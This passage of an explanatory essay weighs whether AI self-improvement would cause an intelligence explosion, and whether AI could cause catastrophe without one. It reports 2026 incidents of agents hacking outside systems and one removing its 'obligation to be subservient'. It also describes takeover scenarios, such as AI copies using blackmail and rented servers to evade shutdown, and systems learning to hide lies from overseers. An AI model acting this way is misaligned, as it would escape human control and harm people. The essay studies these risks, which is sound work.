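- Good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.
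- Growth tends to run into bottlenecks, and one slow step can hold back a whole process.
- Physics limits how far hardware can improve.
- Exponentially more computing has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

The growth equation already accounts for the first reason, that ideas get harder to find. Estimates for AI fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration, so this reason doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

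The last reason depends on how one measures performance. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing takes a system from 90 per cent reliability on a single step to 99 and then 99.9 per cent. In percentage points, the second gain is a tenth the size of the first. But the system now makes one mistake in a thousand steps instead of one in a hundred, so it can complete projects about ten times as long. Progress measured by project length is therefore exponential, even though the gains in reliability are shrinking.

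Physical limits would cap an explosion without preventing it, and the cap could be far above human ability. Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, and much weaker against a burst that fits ten years of progress into one and then levels off. Evidence that AI companies need ever more staff and chips just to maintain their pace of progress would support him, but he would probably be wrong if the pace kept rising while both stayed constant.

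*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes a related argument from history that teachers teach future teachers and better chips run better chip-design software, but neither loop has led to explosive growth. Chan and colleagues reply that AI may differ because it can replace people in a growing share of its own development. Better chips made designers more productive but did not supply more designers.

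The objection from computational complexity is that many problems become exponentially harder as they grow. Suppose the only way to find the best design is to check every combination of yes-or-no choices. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more choices in the same time, and one a million times as fast only about twenty more. If improving AI is like this, even large gains in thinking speed would soon achieve very little.

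But these results mostly concern finding exact solutions to the hardest cases, and engineers rarely need either. Computer scientists have proved that perfect play in chess becomes exponentially harder as the board gets larger, yet programs play far better than people on the ordinary board, though not perfectly. People face the same limits, so complexity theory can't show that human researchers are anywhere near the best possible. The argument supports a ceiling on what the loop could achieve, but we can't tell from it how high that ceiling is. If AI systems of very different designs all stopped improving at about the same level, despite more computing power and better methods, a nearby ceiling would become more likely.

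### Friction that grows with each round

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to keep improving AI, but less and less efficiently. His 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement* lists three things an intelligence explosion would require: models improve themselves in a closed loop, each new model brings larger gains than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will prevent all three, and that in retrospect progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

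The loop could slow because agents are good at improving a single score, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once. A model that predicts text better is not necessarily more useful to people. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in later training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also remembers the excitement about AutoML during his doctorate, which he finished in 2022, but says it never changed his job.

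Extra agents also add less and less. Copies of the same model tend to suggest similar ideas, and somebody has to direct them. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 every day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem.

Money and office politics also slow the loop somewhat, since companies won't hand over billions of dollars' worth of chips without people deciding which projects get them. Lambert considers this a small effect on its own. The essay on automated research predicts that these decisions will be much harder to automate than coding, because they involve strategic trade-offs and disagreements between people.

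These obstacles all reflect what Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake": the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The work of combining improvements may also grow faster than the number of improvements. Ten changes to a training process make 45 pairs in which one change might interfere with the other, and 100 changes make 4,950.

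Whether friction prevents an explosion depends on how quickly the friction grows. Suppose the first round of the loop makes research 50 per cent faster. If the percentage gain then halves each round, research never becomes more than about 2.4 times as fast as at the start. If friction grows more slowly, so that the gains shrink from 50 per cent to 45, 40 and so on down to 5, research ends up almost 11 times as fast, which could still bring a decade of progress in a year.

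METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is consistent with Lambert's view, since he expected 2026 to bring a huge step. It would fit both the first example and the early part of the second. The next few rounds will be more informative. If he is right, the pace should level off even as companies run many more agents, and more and more of the agents' extra work should duplicate what others have done. If the pace doubles again without a large increase in chips or staff, friction is growing too slowly to stop the loop soon.

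### Institutions and the pace of change

A company could have an intelligence explosion in its data centres while hospitals, courts and schools changed very little. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a related view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

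In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether computer simulation could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously, and say they want to measure it partly because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of an explosion.

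Their view is mainly about what happens after a company has a better model, so it does not rule out an explosion. But institutions can also slow the loop. AI companies need customers and investors to pay for chips, so slow adoption could leave them with less money for the next round. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require safety measures before a company expands automated research, or limit how fast capabilities may increase. Such rules would delay the loop for as long as governments could enforce them.

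If AI capabilities rise sharply but businesses, hospitals and governments take years to change how they work, that will support Kapoor and colleagues' argument. The argument applies best to uses of AI that need the consent of customers or regulators, and less well to hacking, which needs neither.

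## Did the case for a fast takeoff depend on self-improvement?

A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI that is too quick for society to respond to. Some arguments for one depend entirely on the loop, so they fail if obstacles like these keep it slow. Others don't need the loop at all. People still disagree about which kind the original argument was.

### Yudkowsky's argument

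In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a long series of blog posts, and in 2011 they debated it in person. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both exchanges. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the event he expected, in which a single AI takes only weeks, or even hours, to become far more intelligent than anything else.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) and the post before it return to the difference between weak and strong self-improvement to compare rates of progress. Evolution improved brains at a roughly steady or slightly accelerating rate. Human brains then improved knowledge and technology at a roughly exponential rate or faster. He saw no reason to expect either pattern from an AI that rewrites its own thinking.

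He compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If $100 earns 10 per cent a year and the owner spends the interest, the total return after ten years is $100. If the owner reinvests it, the return is $159. In equations, where m is the rate of return:

- spending the interest: dy/dt = m
- reinvesting it: dy/dt = m × y

Yudkowsky thought an AI improving itself would almost certainly either stall, because its improvements led to no further ones, or improve explosively. A gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called a narrow "keyhole". He also thought a barrier near human level was unlikely, because evolution had reached the human brain without any visible slowdown, and that brain was only about three times as large as usual for a primate of our size.

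One reader objected that m can have any value. If m is 0.1 a year, y doubles every seven years. If m is 0.7, y doubles every year, and if m is 50, y doubles every five days. All three are exponential growth, and no natural line separates gentle growth from explosive growth. The growth equation for AI research supports this objection, because it can produce results that are neither a fizzle nor a foom. With returns parameters of 0.75 and 1.2, software becomes 14 and 74 times as efficient in five years, respectively.

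Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could call a gentle takeoff unlikely when he also thought that no mathematics could predict a takeoff's course in numbers. Yudkowsky answered that human timescales cover a tiny part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI would probably be far slower or far faster. But people build the AI, its chips and its data centres, which ties its progress to human timescales at the start, so its early speed is not a random draw from that range.

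### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most mental work, and that the economy might then grow much faster. But he doubted the change would be local, with one small project overtaking the rest of the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the argument, compares the progress Hanson expected to the way gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with many people contributing over decades.

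Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools, keeps them secret, and continues until it can dominate most industries. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar in the 1960s, though he wasn't seeking dominance. His team developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext, and used its own inventions in its work. But the team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users, as well as a few big ones.

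History also suggested to him that early adopters of a powerful new technology gain less of an advantage over everyone else than they once did. The first modern humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking land and half by their neighbours copying them. The regions that industrialised first gained a lead, but they needed trade with the rest of the world, and others could copy them.

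By 2011 the disagreement had shifted to what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly content, a huge stock of knowledge and skills. He compared a mind to New York, whose residents would not move to the desert just because somebody had built a better-planned city there. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his similar view that ins
ects' intelligence consists largely of doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

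Yudkowsky thought the design of a mind mattered more. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights as important as the modern theory of causality. If he was right, a small team might find the last few and leap ahead. Hanson thought progress depended on thousands of small improvements, which would mean that no team could find enough of them on its own.

### Whose predictions did better?

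*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate began, compared both men's predictions with what happened and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of scanned human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
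| Can AI projects easily use each other's improvements? | Mostly no | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

The two questions that Hanson got right bear most directly on a local takeoff. AI has advanced by using enormous amounts of computing power, which a small team doesn't have. Yudkowsky had suggested that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Most developers also settled on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help all of them.

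Hanson's view of big insights has held up less well. The transformer was a fairly simple idea that changed the whole field. Leading companies have also become more secretive, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show. Improvements spread slowly if nobody publishes them, even if they are easy to transfer in principle.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known later form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

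rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply 10 units of effort a year and recalcitrance is 5, the system gains 2 points a year.

The system itself begins to supply most of the effort at a point that Bostrom called the crossover. Suppose its effort then equals its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays at 5, intelligence grows by a fifth of its current level each year, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains the same number of points every year and never accelerates. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting from minutes to years was more likely than one lasting decades.

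Under the formula, progress can also speed up sharply without the loop, because recalcitrance can fall. Suppose people still supply 10 units of effort, but one of them makes a discovery that reduces recalcitrance from 5 to 0.05. The system now gains 200 points a year instead of 2, although no AI has done any of the work. Bostrom thought this might happen if a single missing insight had been holding AI back.

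Hanson raised the same objection to the book that he had raised in 2008. If better software makes it easier to write better software, it does so for everyone, and he could not see why one project would improve faster than the rest of the world combined. The formula can't resolve this objection because it describes a single system without its competitors.

### Did deep learning undermine the argument?

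The sceptic who doubted in 2023 that AI would understand its own weights in time to matter also argued that confidence in a sudden jump should have fallen a good deal, though many people seemed as confident as before. Yudkowsky had presented recursive self-improvement as the main reason to expect such a jump, but a neural network cannot quickly rewrite itself as a seed AI would, and training a successor can cost millions or billions of dollars.

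Suppose, for example, that someone thought in 2008 that the loop had a 30 per cent chance of causing a fast takeoff, and that three other independent causes had a 5 per cent chance each. The chance of at least one would be about 40 per cent. If this person later ruled out the loop, their estimate should fall to about 14 per cent, which would still be reason to worry.

A year earlier, Soares and Bensinger had explained the argument's purpose differently in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They say that around 2008 most people who discussed advanced AI thought it could not exceed humans by much, or that economic growth would continue as usual after it arrived. The loop was a simple way to show that these people were wrong. For Soares and Bensinger, the important conclusion was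 that AI would far surpass humans, and a seed AI was only one way for that to happen. They call the argument "super conservative" and say the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero proved it right.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. A new version in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days it beat the 2016 version 100 games to none. AlphaZero soon applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In about two years, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional on equal terms to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky had lost money betting against such fast progress, and he wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate with Hanson.

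These programs are strong evidence that human ability is not a natural limit. They also count against the idea that centuries of accumulated culture would protect people's lead, since AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge of Go strategy. But Go has fixed rules, a perfect measure of success and unlimited practice games, which most valuable work lacks. Few organisations were competing to build Go programs, so one well-funded team could leap ahead more easily than in a crowded industry.

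AlphaZero's self-play was recursive in a limited sense, but the program never became better at AI research.

One reader of Soares and Bensinger replied that their history was misleading. In about 2006 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was raising money to build a seed AI. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky joked that the institute should have been called the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". He described a small team in a basement building an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Soares and Bensinger say that a seed AI was one of his leading guesses, but they leave out that his organisation planned to build one.

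Their conclusion is also less modest than they suggest, because they still hold that a sufficiently smart AI will "rapidly" leave humans behind. AlphaZero did this in a board game, but that is weak evidence about how quickly it would happen in science or business.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, thought the self-improvement loop was still shaping MIRI's whole picture of the future. In 2013 Yudkowsky had used k for the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, and had treated k = 1 as the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Christiano objected that even weak systems can have a k above 1, and that the important question is how long each round takes. If k is 1.1, the number of improvements per round grows a hundredfold in about seven weeks when a round takes a day, but in about 49 years when a round takes a year.

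Christiano expected AI to become useful for AI research at about the same time as for other skilled work, so people would see the acceleration building. That acceleration would still be recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense. Yudkowsky had expected AI to have a special advantage at programming, because people have no natural sense for code as they do for sights and sounds. Christiano pointed out that coding models were learning to program much as people do.

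So far events have mostly supported Christiano. METR could measure a rough doubling of Anthropic's pace while people still directed the research. But Yudkowsky was partly right about programming, because AI has improved faster at coding than at most messier work.

In reply to Christiano, Soares said that his expectation of sudden change did not rest mainly on self-improvement. He thought that humans had crossed some threshold that chimpanzees had not, and that AI might cross a similar one. He also admitted that he and Yudkowsky had perhaps confused the threshold for self-improvement with others in their earlier work. It seems that the case made in 2008 relied heavily on self-improvement, and that its defenders later relied more on other reasons that had received much less attention.

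### Fast takeoff without the loop

*Hard Takeoff* already included those other reasons. In it, Yudkowsky called the loop the biggest factor but "nowhere near being the only such factor". Some of the others work partly by speeding up the loop. In one of his examples, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It then takes over poorly protected computers across the internet, which gives it 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes its work only ten times as fast, the improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement also has more hardware to run on.

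Other routes could produce a jump even if AI never contributed to AI research. One is spare computing power, often called a hardware overhang. If the world has far more computing power than its algorithms can use well, a better algorithm could make AI much more capable without any new chips. Yudkowsky noted that a brain cell fires at most about 100 times a second, while a processor of the time could take two billion steps per second. An algorithm that used this speed well might produce high-quality thought faster than any person could follow.

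On this route, ability would rise sharply with no matching rise in spending. So far, the large gains have come with large increases in computing, and companies already use nearly all the chips they can get, which leaves little idle hardware for today's methods. But if someone found a method a thousand times as efficient, existing data centres could run it, so the possible jump is larger than it was in 2008.

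A much better way of learning could lead to a fast takeoff without self-improvement. Such a method must be possible, since today's models train on vastly more text than any person could read, and human researchers might discover it. The benchmark scores of existing models would give little warning, because they measure progress made with the old method.

The closest recent case is the boost that nostalgebraist credits to reasoning models. It reached OpenAI's models in 2024 and Anthropic's about a year later. This fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, because people found the idea, it sped up progress by far less than a foom would require, and a competitor caught up.

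Deep learning has had no sudden jump to general superhuman ability in the 14 years since it took off in 2012. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance of a jump as equally likely, gives a 1 in 16 chance of one next year and a 40 per cent chance over the next ten years. These numbers are probably too high, because the starting assumption overstates the chance of rare events. But they show that 14 years without a jump is much better evidence against a jump next year than against one in the next decade.

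Yudkowsky's other main suggestion was that there may be a threshold in generality, where a mind becomes far more powerful once it has the last essential part. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have brains with similar anatomy, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. He called this comparison only a light suggestion of a threshold, because millions of years of evolution separate the two species and many small changes could have added up.

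If AI has such a threshold, its abilities should stay limited for a long time and then rise suddenly in many fields at once. The trends up to 2026 look different, because the time horizons of the best models have kept doubling since 2023 and the models have improved faster at coding and mathematics than at open-ended research.

Hanson thought humans had pulled ahead of other apes mainly because they could accumulate culture. If so, language models already have much of this benefit, because they learn from a large share of what people have written. A threshold could still lie ahead, perhaps in research judgement or in learning from long experience. Smooth progress on benchmarks that barely test these abilities would not rule this out.

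The last route is rapid copying, in which a company that has trained one capable model runs many copies at once. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as generating one, because training also requires working out how to change the weights. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. In principle, the same chips could then generate 90 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or a trillion a day. At Chan and colleagues' figure of about 500,000 tokens for a day's work, the copies could do about two million days' work every day.

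On this route, the amount of work AI does would rise suddenly without a jump in any single model's performance. Smooth progress on benchmarks is therefore no evidence against it. A small gain in ability could trigger the rise. If a model can do 95 per cent of a job, every copy still needs some of a person's time, but the use of a slightly better model that can do the whole job is limited only by the supply of chips and demand for the work.

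But a large workforce is not the same as a vastly superhuman mind. Yudkowsky remarked that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. If a model lacked some important ability, all its copies would lack it too. Customers and institutions would also need time to find work for the copies, which would compete for chips with everything else the company runs.

### What falls if the loop is slow?

If the self-improvement loop is slow, the case for a fast takeoff fails in the version where a small team's seed AI makes itself superhuman within hours. It also fails in the more modern version, where millions of automated researchers fit a decade of progress into a year. The modern version requires each round of improvement to be quick and to help the next, though it doesn't require any AI to understand its own weights.

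Evidence against the self-improvement loop barely changes the likelihood of a better algorithm or a threshold in generality. But there is less evidence for either than for the claim that AI can speed up AI research, an effect companies can already measure. Anyone who rejects a fast loop but still expects a takeoff within weeks is relying mainly on an analogy with human evolution and on a discovery nobody has made.

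Fast progress by these routes may also end sooner. A better algorithm gives a single jump, and the next one needs another discovery. If people have to make that discovery at their usual speed, progress could slow again for years. A single jump could still be enough for a fast takeoff if it went far beyond human ability, as it did in Go.

Whether a jump in capability would be confined to one company depends more on secrecy than on self-improvement. Hanson expected competitors to copy any important advance, and with reasoning models they did. But if Anthropic really was about a year behind OpenAI, that delay was long compared with a fast takeoff. If a company found a method that took AI from human level to far beyond it in a month, and its rivals needed a year to copy the method, the company would have the only such system for most of that year.

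## Could AI cause a catastrophe without improving itself?

AI could cause a catastrophe even if it improved slowly. Much of the worry about AI is that it will pursue goals that conflict with ours, which is a separate concern from how quickly it improves. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) reviews the two arguments separately, calling the one about goals the "Problem of Power-Seeking" and the one about rapid improvement the "Singularity Hypothesis".

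An intelligence explosion could contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. An AI that seeks power might improve itself to get more of it, or people might start a loop of self-improvement and end up with an extremely capable AI whose wrong goals lead it to seek power. But a catastrophe might also happen without an intelligence explosion.

### The argument from goals

"Catastrophe" here means that people permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they die out. With self-improvement left out, the argument runs:

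1. People will build AI systems that are very capable and goal-directed.
2. Power and resources help with most goals, so these systems will tend to seek them.
3. Some of the systems will have goals that conflict with what people want.
4. Alone or together, those systems will be able to act on a large enough scale to take control.
5. People will fail to stop them.
6. So people will permanently lose control.

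Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked out a detailed version of this argument. It concerns systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, though not necessarily at everything. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

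| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
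| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. He called the numbers unstable, and low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent.

None of the premises includes the self-improvement loop. Carlsmith says that fast takeoff, an intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement could all make an important difference, but that serious risks can arise without them. The loop could still affect the expected dates, since someone might expect such systems by 2070 partly because they expect AI to help build them. Without that help, the systems might arrive later, but they could still cause a catastrophe.

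### Checking the premises for self-improvement

An obvious reason to build goal-directed AI is that a system that can carry out a whole project saves more work than one that only answers questions. Training on complex tasks might also produce planning that nobody intended. The researcher Eric Drexler, however, argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. This dispute doesn't depend on whether AI can improve itself.

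Another argument for the first premise does implicitly rely on self-modification. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. Someone could charge it a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers, and repeat this indefinitely, so the AI would have a reason to make its preferences consistent. Some people conclude that advanced AI will increasingly behave as if it were maximising a single goal. But Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that this is an argument for the AI being under some pressure to modify itself. Without self-modification, the premise has to rest on what people want from AI and what training produces.

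Grace also doubts that these forces lead to a dangerous kind of goal-directedness. A thermostat pursues a temperature in a weak sense. A more capable system might also control the windows, and an extreme one might build a mining empire to keep the temperature exactly right. She suspects that customers will want something in between, such as an AI that makes good plans for a supermarket chain but doesn't look for bizarre ways to raise the chain's profits. Such an AI might satisfy the first premise but not the second, which requires a system that will take almost any effective route to its goal.

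The second premise rests on the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that a few intermediate aims are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Bostrom's list of these aims includes:

- staying in operation
- keeping one's goals unchanged
- improving one's own thinking
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

Self-improvement is one of the aims on the list, but the premise does not depend on it. Bales and colleagues note that an objection to one aim need not apply to the others, and that Salib argues only against self-improvement. In fact, an AI that avoided self-improvement for Salib's reasons would be pursuing another aim on the list, keeping its goals unchanged.

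Simple systems have already learned to acquire resources. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to control the objects, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away before the seekers could use them.

Carlsmith and Grace both imply that an AI is most likely to seek power when power is easy to get, so the second premise depends partly on the fourth and fifth. Carlsmith says that most people don't devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Grace replies that controlling the universe might help her find romance, but it is far too difficult to be worth considering. Carlsmith also accepts that training might teach an AI never to consider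 seeking power, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they see.

The third premise does not depend on self-improvement, because ordinary training can give a system the wrong goal, as it did with the AI that kept collecting keys it had no use for. Grace argues that errors in more advanced systems might be small enough to be harmless. AI has learned from examples to draw convincing faces, so it might learn human values about as well. But values are harder to check than faces, which anyone can judge by looking, particularly if a system has learned to act as its trainers want while pursuing something else. Grace says this possibility would undermine her comparison.

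Self-improvement could matter most to the fourth and fifth premises, by making AI more capable and leaving people less time to react. Without self-improvement, the argument needs other ways for AI to become powerful enough, and a reason to think that people might fail even with more time.

### People could build superhuman AI themselves

The simplest route is for human researchers to keep developing AI as they do now. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Bales and colleagues summarise, divided the path to superintelligence into three stages: human-level AI, AI that surpasses most people, and AI far beyond any person. He thought people would need only an "extendible" method, one that produces more intelligent systems when they develop it further, to get from the first stage to the second. His argument relies on recursive improvement only to reach the third.

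Researchers have been able to keep extending deep learning so far. On METR's central figures, Anthropic's models would still gain about 18 points a year on its capabilities index without help from AI. There is also no obvious reason for progress to stop at human level. Carlsmith points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while data centres have neither limit. Without AI's help, people might take decades to build systems that go far beyond human ability, but the argument from goals doesn't depend on how soon they do it.

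### Human-level AI in very large numbers

AI might not have to surpass people at all. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calculated how many copies of a human-level AI a company could run with the computing power it had used for training. He took his figures from an earlier report by Cotra and assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036:

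10³⁰ calculations for training / 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run one copy = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

If training took a year, the same chips could then run about 300 million copies at once. That is roughly 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. If training took three months, the company would need four times as many chips, so it could run four times as many copies.

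These figures are rough. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers, 15 times fewer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, though they might spend much of their time waiting for things to happen in the physical world.

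The copies could grow in number without becoming more capable. If they earned enough to rent twice as many chips, they could run twice as many copies of the same model. Karnofsky notes that they could also research ways to run more copies on the same chips. That would add a feedback loop, but he thinks the first few hundred million copies would already be a serious threat.

People could try to switch off the servers, so the AI copies would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests they might use payment, persuasion or blackmail to get people to rent property and servers for them. These sites would look like human businesses to the authorities. The AIs could then use the servers to make money, recruit more people and develop weapons.

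The scenario assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and will work together, and Karnofsky leaves the reasons for another essay. His calculation therefore supports the fourth premise but not the first three. Three hundred million copies doing unrelated jobs for different customers would act together against humanity only if they shared an aim that conflicted with ours.

### A dangerous technology could come first

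An AI might also learn to build something deadly before it learned to redesign itself. Soares and Bensinger write that the first very capable AI could have a mind so complicated and messy that it would master nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it understood its own workings. Its workings could plausibly be harder to understand than nanotechnology, because chemistry and biology have textbooks and a long record of experiments, while nobody can yet explain how a large neural network does most of what it does.

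Their point is strongest if self-improvement means an AI directly modifying itself. AI already helps to build its successors, so a dangerous technology can no longer arrive before that form of self-improvement has begun, though it could arrive without depending on it. Developing such a technology would also take more than reasoning. Carlsmith notes that developing weapons can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time and could attract attention.

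One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving?* expects AI to be able to take over the world before it can build a stronger AI that perfectly shares its values. If so, an AI that, for Salib's reasons, declined to build a successor could still be dangerous, as Salib accepts.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could also hand control to AI little by little. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any sudden jump in capability or any coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power:

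1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
3. These systems then need people less, so people have less influence over them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
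5. Eventually people have too little influence to reverse the change.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted. People might stay rich for some time through welfare payments or shares in companies. But if AI systems competed with them for land and energy, even basic necessities could become unaffordable.

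This route doesn't depend on the second premise, since no AI has to seek power. It does require AI that can outperform people in almost every role, which is demanding, but human researchers could build such AI over decades.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows the process, such as people noticing what is happening and organising, protesting and fighting back. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out to competitors who don't. The objection is strongest early on, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People could probably stop the process if they acted while their work still mattered, but at that point they might have seen only a small part of the harm.

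People can also hand over decisions to AI without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that they may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the systems they use. They lose control permanently only when they have no realistic way to take it back.

Deliberate misuse could also cause a catastrophe. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon might be doing exactly what its user asked, so its goals need not conflict with the user's, and it may need little autonomy. But an attack that killed millions of people would still be far from ending humanity. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, people are spread across the world and live in very different conditions, so any argument for extinction has to explain why no group would survive and recover.

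### Would people have time to stop it?

Without a rapid jump in capability, people should get some warning before a catastrophe. The first AIs to lie, steal or break out of tests would probably do so clumsily, and their developers would catch them. Carlsmith calls such incidents "warning shots" and expects a good number of them before any large disaster. They could lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. People have held back from using technologies before. Countries such as the United States made much less use of nuclear power after several accidents, and people have so far chosen not to clone humans.

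AI companies had many warnings in 2026. The best known, according to *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026), was an OpenAI agent that hacked a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reports a similar incident that OpenAI did not disclose at first. In September, OpenAI introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In one of the six incidents it disclosed, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

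By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the incidents critical but did not discover them until months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

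These incidents show that agents can take harmful actions in the real world that their developers didn't intend. Breaking into a computer system takes hacking skill and some persistence, but not the ability to redesign oneself. The incidents are much weaker evidence of lasting goals, since an agent might break into a server only to finish a task. Agents that gathered resources for later use, or pursued the same hidden aim while working for different users, would be better evidence for the kind of goal-directedness in the argument. The delays in discovering the incidents bear more directly on the fifth premise, because nobody can correct behaviour they haven't noticed.

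Carlsmith doubts that warnings would be enough even if people noticed them. Penalising an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting when people would catch them, so incidents could become rarer without the systems' goals improving. Some companies may also carry on despite warnings. Climate change is still getting worse, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s. Time helps only if people use it to correct the goals behind the systems' bad behaviour as well as the behaviour.

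Slow progress would probably also leave many companies and governments with AI of similar ability. One company's system could then help detect or resist another's, as countries do with their armies. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between AIs won't protect people if the AIs cooperate against them. Carlsmith makes a similar point using chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it.

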